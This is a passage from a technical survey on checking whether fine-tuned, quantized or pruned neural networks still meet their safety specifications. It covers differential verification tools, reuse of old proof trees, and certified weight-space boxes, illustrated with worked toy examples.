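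The best reply is to measure a network update by how far the weights move, not by how many change. If the specification holds with some margin, a small enough movement cannot violate it. In the toy network, the weaker property that y never falls below −3 survives until the altered weight reaches 2.5. The proof may also keep its structure. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* reused the case splits from old proofs after rounding the weights of five image classifiers. For all five, this reduced the verification effort more with 16-bit rounding than with the coarser 8-bit rounding. The effort there did depend on the size of the difference, as Strichman and Godlin hoped it would for programs. But later layers can multiply a small shift in an early one, so a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in the output.

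### Unchanged parts as black boxes

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the earlier layers compute the same values h for both networks. Regression verification would replace them with one symbol, and in a program the two copies of that symbol often cancel. They do not cancel here, because changing the last layer's weights from W to W + E changes the output by Eh. The proof can therefore treat the earlier layers as a black box only if it also has bounds on h.

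With that label, a short calculation yields an advance guarantee. Suppose the specification requires a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights c, to stay above some limit, and the old proof leaves a margin m. Let η be the greatest possible length of the vector h, and δ the greatest permitted size of E, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The update can shift the weighted sum by at most ‖c‖ηδ, where ‖c‖ is the length of c. The property therefore survives if

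δ ≤ m / (‖c‖η).

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* proves that, under this condition, the old proof's case splits also suffice for the new network. In the toy network, interval bounds show that y never falls below −2, so a limit of −3 leaves a margin of 1. The hidden units are at most 4 and 2, so η = √20, or about 4.5, and ‖c‖ = 1 because there is a single output. Any change to the two output weights with a combined size of up to 0.22 is therefore safe. This figure is cautious because it allows for a change in any direction. For the weight on h₂ alone, interval bounds permitted a decrease of 0.5.

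This argument fails when adapters, small trainable additions such as LoRA's pairs of matrices, sit in every layer. Changing the first layer changes the inputs to every later layer, so even a frozen layer between two adapted ones produces different outputs in the two networks. A shared symbol guarantees equal outputs only for equal inputs, so it gives no information here.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) offers a way around this. The method stores the range that the old proof established for each layer's values, and the last range lies inside the set of safe outputs. The new network is safe if each layer still maps everything in the previous layer's stored range into its own. The ranges work like contracts between neighbouring layers, and because each check involves only one layer, all the checks can run in parallel. If a layer fails its check, the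 method computes a wider range for it and propagates that range forward until a later stored range contains the result. If none does, the whole network may need verifying again.

Cheng and Yan tried this on a network that steers a one-tenth-scale car using camera images. After four successive rounds of fine-tuning, the checks took between 4% and 38% of the original verification time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The image-processing layers at the front of the network stayed frozen, and the proof did not cover them.

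Developers could also choose wider contracts to leave room for later updates. In the toy network, suppose the contract lets h₂ rise to 3. Since h₁ is never negative, y still cannot fall below −3, and the first-layer weight between x₁ and h₂ can grow from 1 to 1.5 without rechecking the output layer. However, this uses up the whole margin, so the output weight of −1 on h₂ cannot fall. To let both layers change, the contracts might cap h₂ at 2.5 and let the output weight fall to −1.2, which still keeps y from falling below −3 because 2.5 × 1.2 = 3. With adapters in dozens of layers, each layer would get only a small share of the margin.

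### Updates that do not aim to preserve behaviour

Compiler writers design each stage to preserve the program's meaning. Quantization and pruning have a similar aim for networks. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, so that the network does the same task with less memory or computing. Both preserve behaviour only approximately, but the number format limits how far quantization can move each weight. Rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 256 evenly spaced values moves none of them by more than 0.004, whatever the data, so a proof has only a small, known class of updates to cover.

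Gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, moves the weights in whichever direction most quickly reduces the error on the new examples. Nothing in that rule refers to an old specification, and even harmless data can lead to a violation. In the toy network, let fine-tuning change only the output weight on h₂, from −1 to −1 + u, with the specification that y never falls below −3. The only training example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, with a desired output of −2, which the specification allows. Both hidden units equal 1 there, so y = u and the squared error is (u + 2)². With a learning rate of 0.25, each step halves the distance between u and −2:

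| Step | u | Squared error on the example | y at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −3 |
| 3 | −1.75 | 0.06 | −3.5 |

The third step breaks the specification at an input outside the training data, while the training error keeps falling. Developers can add a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, but this only discourages violations and does not rule them out.

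A better reply comes from work on compilers. Leroy showed that an unproved compiler can be trusted if a verified check accepts its output, regardless of how the compiler works or what its writers intended. The same argument applies if gradient descent takes the compiler's place. The developer trains the network, runs the check, and releases the new weights only if they pass. A complete method would accept the weights after step 2 above and reject them after step 3.

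The aim of the update therefore affects how often the check passes, but not whether a pass is correct. The pass rate still matters a lot in practice, because a procedure whose results nearly always fail the check is as useless as a compiler that rejects every program. Small steps should make passing more likely. Cheng and Yan assume fine-tuning with a very small learning rate, such as 0.001, so that the old and new weights differ only slightly.

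### Having a specification at all

No C program should dereference a null pointer or read outside the memory it owns, whatever its purpose, so Lahiri and colleagues could place the same test before every memory access in any program. A standard network has no equivalent specification. It maps one list of numbers to another, and nothing in the computation distinguishes a disastrous output from a good one, so someone has to specify which outputs are bad.

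Specifying a safety property is often feasible for small control networks. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes the usual form, in which a condition on the inputs covers situations where a vehicle is near an obstacle, and a condition on the output specifies the action that would cause a collision.

Image recognition is harder to specify, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show, say, a car that has drifted to the left of its lane. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) instead specifies a set of possible states of the world, such as all the positions of the car, and describes how each state produces an input to the network. The state determines the correct answer, so a proof can cover every input that the description generates. It does not cover other images, such as a foggy road if the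 description includes only clear weather.

Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer from a chat model. The old model's behaviour on a protected set of prompts can be used instead, but that behaviour includes the old model's mistakes.

### What cheap machine-written proofs change

AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a proof of that theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the 13 million lines in 11 days, largely autonomously. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents that reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to roughly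 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

This weakens Pnueli and colleagues' objection that proving a compiler correct freezes its design, since agents might redo the proof within days of a revision. It could likewise be practical for network developers to prove that their training code keeps the weights within a permitted region, or that their verifier is sound, and to redo the proof whenever the code changes.

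Verifying a particular network is different because much of the work is computation over a number of cases that can grow exponentially, and because trained weights come with no explanation of why a property should hold. The mathematical agents had more to start from. According to Martin, the 1,000 agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in them, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved. Axiom's agents also began with a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published alongside the proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

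In both projects, people had also decided which theorem to prove before the agents started. Making proofs easier to produce does not determine what should be proved about a network. An AI system could draft a specification, but someone would still have to judge whether it describes the behaviour they want.

No amount of work on a proof can establish a false statement. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, and for one flawed argument the team found another way to prove the same conclusion, which was possible because the theorem is true. In the toy network, the statement that y never falls below −3 is false after the third step of gradient descent, so it has no proof. A verifier can at best return the counterexample, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and the developer then has to change the weights.

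## Checking a new network against an old one

A developer who has fine-tuned a verified network can use the old network and its proof to help check the new weights. One approach compares the two networks and bounds how far their outputs can differ, much as translation validation compares a compiler's output with its source. The other verifies the original specification again, starting from the cases into which the old proof divided the problem.

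### Two definitions of equivalence

Two networks f and f′ are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if their outputs differ by at most ε for every x in X:

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

If the networks have several outputs, the condition usually applies to each one. Classifiers, which score every class and choose the highest-scoring one, can also be checked for top-class equivalence. This requires both networks to choose the same class for every x in X.

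Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the old network scores a picture 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and the new one scores it 0.49 and 0.51. Each score has moved by only 0.02, but the answer has changed. If the scores instead go from 10 and 0 to 5 and 0, the answer stays the same although one score has moved by 5.

If the old network meets a specification with enough margin, a proof of ε-equivalence shows that the new network meets it too. In the toy network, y is never negative, so y never falls below −3 in any network within 3 of it. In a classifier, a class that leads all others by more than 2ε stays on top, since its score can drop by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε. Top-class equivalence needs no margin, but it preserves only specifications about which class scores highest.

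### Bounding the difference layer by layer

The simplest way to compare two networks is to compute the output range of each and subtract, but this ignores that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* gives the example of f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The outputs never differ by more than 0.1, but subtracting their ranges only shows that the difference lies between −4.1 and 4.1.

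ReluDiff instead pairs each unit in the old network with its counterpart in the new one. For every pair it computes the range of each unit and, separately, the range of the difference between them. Its main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, and the new version rounds every weight to a whole number. With x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, the first hidden layer computes the following before the ReLUs:

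```
          old                  new
unit 1:   1.9*x1 - 2.1*x2      2*x1 - 2*x2
unit 2:   1.1*x1 + x2          x1 + x2
```

For unit 1, the new value minus the old is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. For unit 2 it is −0.1x₁, between −0.6 and −0.4.

The ReLU is applied next. Unit 2 is always positive in both networks, so its difference stays the same. Unit 1 can be positive or negative in both, but its value is always larger in the new network. A ReLU can't reverse the order of two numbers or widen the gap between them, so the difference afterwards lies between 0 and 1.1. Subtracting the unit's two ranges, 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.3, would have given −9.3 to 10.

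In later layers, the difference along each connection has two sources. If w and w′ are the old and new weights, and h and h′ the old and new values of the unit they start from, then

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. If a connection from unit 1 had weight 0.9 in the old network and 1 in the new one, it would contribute between 0 and 1.1 + 0.1 × 9.3 = 2.03. ReluDiff adds up the contributions to each unit, applies the rule for the ReLU and moves on to the next layer. In the example, it finds that the difference between the two outputs lies between −0.53 and 6.81, whereas subtracting the output ranges gives −25.76 to 22.93.

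If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero in every layer, so a single pass proves them equal. The general verifiers mentioned earlier could not prove this even in several hours.

The method also works well on the toy network, where h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the update raises the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.1. The update adds 0.1x₁, which is at most 0.2, to the input of the ReLU, so y falls by at most 0.2. Since the old y is never negative, the new y is never below −0.2. This bound is the exact minimum, and deriving it required no new analysis of the whole network.

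When the bounds are too wide, ReluDiff tests sample inputs for a real violation. If it finds none, it halves the range of one input and analyses both halves. It chooses the input with the greatest estimated effect on the difference between the networks, which may not be the input that most affects the output.

*ReluDiff* reports tests on 49 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digit recognition and human activity recognition from phone sensors. The update cut each weight from 32 bits to 16. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 problems, while the better of two general verifiers proved 413. For one aircraft property, ReluDiff checked 42 networks in less than 50 seconds, while the general verifier took more than six hours.

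On the largest network, which had 4,096 hidden units, ReluDiff proved all 100 problems in which three pixels of an image could take any value, taking about three seconds each. When every pixel could change by three grey levels out of 255, it proved only 22 of 100. The tool also bounds only the score of the target class, so its proofs do not show that this class still has the highest score.

### Keeping more information at each ReLU

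ReluDiff loses precision when a ReLU may be on or off. In the example above, it records only that the difference at unit 1 lies between 0 and 1.1 after the ReLU. It discards the upper bound 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is often well below 1.1.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps such relations. It plots the difference after the ReLU against two quantities from before the ReLU, the old network's value and the difference, which gives a surface in three dimensions. ReluDiff encloses this surface between two horizontal planes, and NeuroDiff between two tilted ones, which fit more closely.

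NeuroDiff also represents some of the uncertain differences as variables, such as x₃, and carries them forward through the network. If one path later adds x₃ and another subtracts it, the two cancel exactly. If NeuroDiff kept only the range of x₃, 0 to 1.1, it would have to allow for any result from −1.1 to 1.1. Each variable adds computation, and too many can reduce the benefit, so NeuroDiff introduces them selectively.

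Paulsen and Wang compare the methods on a small network like the one above, with both inputs between −2 and 2:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the output ranges | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Tilted planes | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Tilted planes and one named difference | −1.65 to 1.18 |

In their tests, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

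### Comparing networks with zonotopes

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes each unit by a zonotope, a set of values given by a sum of shared unknowns. In the toy network, the inputs lie between 0 and 2, so they can be written as x₁ = 1 + a and x₂ = 1 + b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Then h₁ is exactly 2 + a + b, and the value before the second ReLU is a − b.

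That value can be anywhere from −2 to 2, so the ReLU is uncertain. The method replaces it with a straight line and an error term:

h₂ = ½(a − b) + ½ + ½c,

where c is a new unknown between −1 and 1. For every a and b, some value of c gives the true h₂. The output is then

y = h₁ − h₂ = 1.5 + 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.5c,

which is never below 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. Interval bounds gave −2, and the true minimum is 0. The improvement comes from using the same a and b in both hidden units, which lets part of their effect cancel.

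Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, calculates a zonotope each for the old network, the new network and the difference between them, all with shared unknowns. It updates the difference using the same two-part rule as ReluDiff. If the result is too loose, it splits the input region. It never splits on the state of a ReLU, so it is not guaranteed to reach an answer.

### Which kinds of equivalence benefit

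Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without the zonotope for the difference. On a digit classifier with 5% of its units removed, VeryDiff proved 352 cases of ε-equivalence with this zonotope and 23 without it. For top-class equivalence, the version with the zonotope proved slightly fewer cases, 885 against 895, and was usually slower.

Suppose the difference analysis shows that an update changes one class's lead over another by at most 0.2. Top-class equivalence has to cover inputs where the old lead was almost zero, and there the new lead could be about −0.2, which would change the answer. If the requirement covers only inputs with an old lead of at least 0.6, the new lead is at least 0.4 and the answer stays the same. Teuber and colleagues argue that small leads limit every method based on differences, whatever shapes it uses for its bounds.

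They therefore propose a weaker property based on confidence. Classifiers often use a function called softmax to convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these serves as the network's confidence in its answer. The new network has to choose the same class as the old one whenever the old one's confidence is at least p. This is a form of conditional equivalence because it covers only those inputs.

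If the confidence is at least p, the winning score leads every other score by at least

ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 the lead is about 2.2, which allows the networks to differ somewhat. For p = 0.5 the lead is zero and this advantage disappears. With two classes, the conditions on the lead and on confidence are equivalent. With five classes and p = 0.9, the condition on the lead also admits some inputs with a confidence of only 69%. A proof is still valid because it covers more inputs than necessary, but a counterexample may have a confidence below the threshold. The property also relies on the old network's confidence, so if the old network is confidently wrong about an input, the new one must give the same wrong answer.

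VeryDiff's results depend heavily on the kind of update:

| Networks and property | Update | Hidden units | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, outputs within 0.05 | 5–30% of units removed | 300 | 150 of 306 | 153 |
| Digits, outputs within 1 | 5% of units removed | 200 | 352 of 701 | 62 |
| Digits, outputs within 1 | 21% or 51% of weights removed, then more training | 200 to 3,072 | 484 of 3,200 | 310 |
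| Particle collisions, same class when confident | 10–50% of units removed, then more training | 40 to 160 | 77 of 1,600 | 1,427 |

Each problem had a time limit of two minutes in the first three rows and ten minutes in the last. VeryDiff settled almost every case on the aircraft networks, but it left about three quarters unresolved on the retrained digit networks, which are the closest of the first three rows to fine-tuning.

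In the last row, most of the properties were false. Some updates were severe, so this does not show how often a careful update would break the properties. One network lost 30% of its units, and its accuracy fell from about 75% to 34% even with more training. The tests also included confidence thresholds as low as 0.5 and very large input regions. VeryDiff found no genuine counterexample in 173 cases. It proved 77 of these, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved 18. On problems both tools could solve, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster.

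Some of these proofs guarantee very little, because they hold only where the old network is 99.99999% confident. A more useful proof covered a 40-unit network that had 10% of its units removed and was then trained for one more pass through the data. VeryDiff proved in five minutes that the new network agreed with the old one wherever the old one was at least 90% confident. Without the zonotope for the difference, the tool had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

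The speed-up from difference reasoning shrinks as the weights change more. On networks that classify grains of rice, it was typically more than 100-fold when the absolute weight changes added up to less than 20, and it declined for larger changes. It was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two. Deeper networks had larger total weight differences, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that approximation errors also accumulate from layer to layer.

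ReluDiff conservatively rounds its bounds outwards, but Teuber and colleagues point out that this does not account for rounding errors when the network itself runs. They say that none of the available equivalence tools has a principled argument for soundness with rounded arithmetic, so they left the 16-bit networks out of their tests. The proofs about those networks therefore apply to exact arithmetic and may not hold when a device runs them.

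Transformers, the networks behind large language models, pose another problem, because they multiply together values that both depend on the input. A similar rule still applies, since

a′b′ − ab = a′(b′ − b) + (a′ − a)b.

Each term in ReluDiff's rule contains a known number, either w′ or w′ − w. Here all four factors are known only as ranges, so the bounds can widen faster. This doesn't rule out a proof, but results on small ReLU networks are weak evidence that the method would work on a large transformer.

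### Starting from the cases in the old proof

Complete verifiers usually work by branch and bound. They first try to prove the specification for the whole input region with a fast approximation. If that fails, they pick a ReLU that could be on or off, split the problem into those two cases, and try to prove each one. They continue splitting until they have proved every case or found a counterexample.

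IVAN, the tool from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, stores these splits as a specification tree. The root is the whole problem, each branching is a split on one ReLU, and the leaves are the cases that the verifier proved.

Suppose the specification for the toy network is that y never falls below −1. As in the earlier example, interval bounds fail on the whole problem, but splitting on the second ReLU proves the specification. The proof took three attempts, one for the root and one for each leaf. After the weight rises from 1 to 1.1, a verifier can skip the root and start at the leaves. When the ReLU is on, y is now 2x₂ − 0.1x₁, which is never below −0.2. When it is off, y is still x₁ + x₂, which is never negative. Both leaves pass, so the new proof takes two attempts.

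Reusing the old tree is sound because a ReLU is always either on or off, whatever the weights. The boundary between on and off moves from x₂ = x₁ to x₂ = 1.1x₁, but every input still falls into one of the two cases. If IVAN can't verify a leaf on the new network, it splits that leaf further. An unsuitable tree can therefore slow verification, but it can't make the result wrong.

IVAN also shortens the tree before using it. It scores each split by how much the lower bound improved in the two cases, using the smaller improvement. If the score is too low, IVAN removes the split, keeps the branch whose bound had changed least, and discards the other branch along with all the cases below it. The remaining splits still divide up all the inputs, because the kept branch no longer assumes anything about the removed ReLU. When IVAN needs new splits, it prioritizes ReLUs that were useful in the old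 proof. In the paper's example, which has four ReLUs, verification from scratch takes nine attempts. Starting from the old leaves takes five, and removing a weak split at the root reduces this to three.

On five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 units, IVAN reduced the total verification time by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4 after rounding to 16 bits, and by 1.25 to 2.0 after rounding to 8 bits. On the aircraft networks, the factors were 9.5 for 16 bits and 3.1 for 8 bits. Most of the saving came from difficult cases. The most improved case took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN. Easy cases sometimes became slightly slower, because storing the tree takes time.

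A stress test changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was faster than starting over on all five classifiers. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four, taking about 1.75 times as long on one of them. According to the paper, even the 2% changes alter a network more than rounding, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. But the experiments included no fine-tuned networks, so the speed-up for fine-tuning is an extrapolation.

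Other information from an old proof may become false when the weights change. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store combinations of ReLU states in which the verifier has ruled out a violation, so that later searches can skip them. On 491 problems from a spacecraft docking system, this reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. However, their soundness proof requires the network to stay the same and only allows the specification's input region or set of forbidden outputs to shrink.

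For example, suppose one ReLU is on when x₁ > x₂ and another when x₂ > x₁, so they are never on together. If an update changes the first condition to 1.1x₁ > x₂, both are on at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.05. A verifier that still skipped this combination could miss a violation there. IVAN avoids this problem by checking each leaf again with the new weights. Stored combinations can still speed up verification of a single new version, for instance when the verifier has to divide its input region many times.

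### Storing bounds that cover many updates

The old analysis can also produce bounds that apply to more than one set of weights. An interval network has a range in place of each weight. In the toy network, let the weight from x₁ to h₂ lie anywhere between 1 and 1.2, and the output weight on h₂ between −1.2 and −1. Then h₂ is at most 2.4 and y is never below −1.2 × 2.4 = −2.88. This proves that every network with weights in these ranges keeps y above −3, so a developer can approve an update just by checking that the new weights are within these ranges. If the developer does the calculation before training and keeps the weights within the ranges during training, the property is guaranteed in advance.

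*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* takes this approach. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan instead store ranges for each layer's values. Their check can accept large changes to individual weights if the changes mostly cancel out. For example, if two inputs to a unit are always nearly equal, raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has little effect on the unit. An interval network with narrow weight ranges would still reject the update.

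When an update affects only the last layer, the verifier can keep all its results about the earlier layers and recompute just the output. How much this achieves depends on what it stored. Suppose the output weight on h₂ changes from −1 to −1.2. From the ranges of h₁ and h₂ alone, the verifier can show only that y never falls below −2.4. If it also stored the fact that h₁ is never smaller than h₂, then

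y = h₁ − 1.2h₂ ≥ −0.2h₂ ≥ −0.4,

which is the exact minimum. Working out such relations costs more at first, but every later update to the last layer can use them.

### Why reuse may still mean starting over

Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input on which a ReLU network violates its specification is NP-complete. Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. Checking ε-equivalence is also coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved that the same is true of top-class equivalence, and that the version based on confidence is at least as hard.

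These results concern arbitrary pairs of networks, so one might hope that a small update is always easy to check. A simple construction shows otherwise. Let g be any ReLU network with one output, and build a larger network that computes

h = ReLU(g(x)) and y = 0 × h.

The specification is that y is never positive. The old proof is trivial, because y is always 0. If an update changes the last weight from 0 to 0.001, the specification holds only if g is never positive on the input region, and proving that can be as hard as any verification problem. The old proof doesn't help, because it doesn't depend on g. Its specification tree has only a root, so IVAN would have to start from the beginning.

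The difficulty arises because the old network met its specification with no margin. If the specification allowed y to be up to 0.01 and h had a stored upper bound of 10, a single multiplication would be enough to approve the update.

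## Regions of weight space in which every network meets the specification

Verifying an interval network proves a property for every set of weights in a box, but the box is usually a narrow one around the old weights, so the next update may fall outside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute the box before fine-tuning begins, make it as large as they can, and then constrain training to stay inside it.

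### Safe procedures and safe regions

In symbols, a training procedure M that turns the current weights θ and a dataset D′ into an update is δ-safe if, for every D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here E averages the score φ over the old task's inputs x and correct answers y. If φ is again one minus the accuracy, δ = 0.1 means the model must keep at least 90% accuracy on the old task.

Nobody can test a procedure on every possible dataset, so the method replaces this condition with one on the weights. A locally invariant domain is a set T of weights that contains θ, consists of one connected piece, and satisfies

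E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

A procedure that only ever returns weights in T is δ-safe, because the dataset can affect only which member of T comes out.

To leave room for learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest T, measured for example by volume, that satisfies this condition. Finding this maximal region is intractable over all connected sets, since the true set of safe weights can have any shape. They simplify the problem by considering only boxes, which have a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and by averaging over a finite sample of examples. The same approach works in principle for zonotopes.

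*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) instead starts from a set of weights that contains every model training could have produced if someone had replaced up to k of the training examples. This set alone guarantees nothing about behaviour, but if it lay entirely inside a locally invariant domain, training on any dataset with up to k replacements would be safe without further restrictions.

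### Interval bounds when the weights vary

Here interval bound propagation is applied with each input fixed and the weights varying, whereas in the earlier examples the weights were mostly fixed and the inputs varied. From the second layer onwards, both the weights and the values they multiply are intervals, so the method needs a rule for multiplying two interval matrices.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a formula by Rump. For a matrix A with a lower and an upper limit on every entry, let Ac be the midpoint of the two limits and Ar half the distance between them, and define Bc and Br in the same way for B. Every possible product then lies between these limits:

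```
lower = Ac*Bc - |Ac|*Br - Ar*|Bc| - Ar*Br
upper = Ac*Bc + |Ac|*Br + Ar*|Bc| + Ar*Br
```

The star stands for ordinary matrix multiplication, and the bars take the absolute value of each entry. The formula needs four multiplications, so bounding the outputs of all the networks in a box takes at most about four times as much computation as running one of them. After each multiplication, the method adds the limits on the offsets and applies the activation function to both ends of each range. Applying the function to the ends is valid for any function that never decreases, such as the ReLU.

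For each example, the last layer gives a range for each class's score. If the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest score for every other class, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is a lower bound on the sample accuracy of every network in the box.

### A box with two weights

A network with a single input x = 1 shows what a certified box allows and what it excludes. Its score is

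score = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x) − 4,

and the network is safe if the score is positive. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the score is 2.

Let both weights vary by up to r in either direction. The score is lowest when both are at their lower limits, where it equals

(3 − r)(2 − r) − 4 = r² − 5r + 2.

The lowest score is positive for r below (5 − √17)/2, or about 0.438. With r = 0.4, w₁ can range from 1.6 to 2.4 and w₂ from 2.6 to 3.4, and the lowest score is 0.16.

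Multiplying the lower limits gives this result exactly, but Rump's formula is slightly looser. It gives a lowest score of 2 − 5r − r², so it certifies boxes only up to r of about 0.372, which excludes r = 0.4. The difference comes from the last term. When both weights fall by r, the product of the two changes is +r², but Rump's formula uses −r², which would require one weight to rise while the other falls.

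Suppose that fine-tuning now produces w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 3.5. The score would be 0.2, so these weights are safe, but they lie outside the box with r = 0.4. The method moves each weight to the nearest permitted value, which gives w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 3.4 and a score of 1.44. The new weights are also safe, but they differ from the ones that fine-tuning produced for the new task.

The obstacle in this case is the shape of the region, so tighter bounds would not help. Any box that contains both the original weights and the proposal also contains w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 3, where the score is −0.4. The score never falls below 0.2 on the straight line from the original weights to the proposal, so this line is a locally invariant domain. A zonotope can fit closely around such a line because its sides can be tilted.

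Intervals also lose information in later layers. The hidden unit's value, h, lies between 1.6 and 2.4. Suppose the following layers compute 2h − h. The result is h, so the range should not change. Interval arithmetic bounds 2h between 3.2 and 4.8 and then subtracts h as if the two were unrelated, which gives a range from 0.8 to 3.2, three times as wide as the true range.

Averaging over examples also loosens the bound. Suppose a network classifies one example correctly whenever a certain weight is above −0.5, and another whenever the same weight is below 0.5. If the weight can lie between −1 and 1, every network in the box gets at least one of the two right, so accuracy is at least 50%. But the method finds the worst weight for each example separately, so it cannot guarantee either one and certifies an accuracy of zero.

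### Searching for a large box

Let α be the list of all the limits that define a box T(α), and let g(α) be the interval bound on the average score φ in that box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the size of the box and the safety limit in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − g(α)).

The nonnegative number λ weights the penalty for breaking the limit. The optimization maximizes L over α while minimizing it over λ. If a box breaks the limit, δ − g(α) is negative, so L decreases without bound as λ grows. If the box is strictly within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it depends only on the size of the box.

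The search alternates small steps in λ and α. Since λ should reduce L, it moves against its gradient, which is δ − g(α). Since α should increase L, it moves along its gradient:

λ ← max(0, λ − η_d(δ − g(α)))

α ← α + η_p ∇L(α, λ)

η_d and η_p are step sizes, and ∇L is the gradient with respect to α. For example, if δ is 0.10 and the bound g is 0.15, λ rises by 0.05η_d. The larger λ makes the next steps in α more likely to shrink the box.

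The paper prints both updates with the opposite signs. As printed, they would lower λ whenever a box broke the limit and shrink the box whenever λ was zero. The printed signs are correct for −L, with a minimum over α and a maximum over λ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used an optimisation library that follows this convention, which Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cooper*. Most likely, the equations follow the library's convention and the Lagrangian does not. The program presumably has the right signs, because the boxes grew during the search.

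The search also needs a score that changes smoothly. Accuracy stays constant until an example's predicted class changes and then jumps, so the method uses soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

The result depends on how one measures size. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), which applies the method to control policies, uses the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths. This strongly discourages shrinking any weight's interval to zero. In the two-weight example, this measure with exact bounds gives half-widths of about 0.37 for w₁ and 0.55 for w₂. The interval for w₁ is narrower because w₂ multiplies every change in w₁ by about three.

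### The final certificate

The search uses random batches of examples and a substitute for accuracy, so the final box may not meet the requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore recompute the bound for that box using the true accuracy. Only this recomputed bound is a guarantee, subject to the margin for sampling error described earlier.

The search for a box does not need to be proved correct, because the box is checked afterwards, as with the unproved graph-colouring program in CompCert. A wrong sign or a badly chosen step size in the search could produce a tiny box or one that fails the final check, but it could not make an invalid box pass. Only the interval arithmetic and the code that keeps training inside the box have to be correct.

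### Keeping training inside the box

Projection onto a box is simple because clipping each weight separately is enough, as in the example above. Developers can add this step to any training algorithm, usually after every gradient step. For other shapes, the nearest point can be hard to find, but any point inside the region will do because the guarantee covers all of them.

The most useful boxes often appear early in the search, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save the current box at regular intervals and certify each saved box separately. On handwritten digits, they ran 200 steps and saved every twentieth box. During later training, the program can project the weights onto the nearest saved box or onto the one that gives the lowest error on the current batch. Switching between boxes is safe because each one is certified.

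When a model learns several tasks in a row, it has to stay safe on all the earlier ones. After each task, the method computes a box for that task around the current weights and keeps only its overlap with the previous box. If the first task allows a weight between 1.6 and 2.4 and the second allows 1.3 to 2.1, both guarantees hold as long as the weight stays between 1.6 and 2.1.

The two boxes always share at least the current weights, because training kept them in the old box and the new box is built around them. But if the network cannot meet the requirement on the new task, no box exists for that task. The permitted region can never grow, so later tasks tend to have less room than earlier ones.

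With stored examples from old tasks, the method can compute a new box around the current weights that covers all the tasks together and need not lie inside the old one. In the experiments, the method did this when accuracy on the new task fell short of a target, using 200 stored examples per task for each new box. The disadvantage is that developers have to keep the old data, which privacy rules may forbid.

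### InterContiNet, the earlier method

The idea of nested boxes comes from research on continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak et al., 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which represents each task by a box of weights inside the previous task's box.

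InterContiNet gives every weight a centre and a radius, and trains them in two phases. It first trains the centres in the ordinary way, using a formula that keeps them inside the old box:

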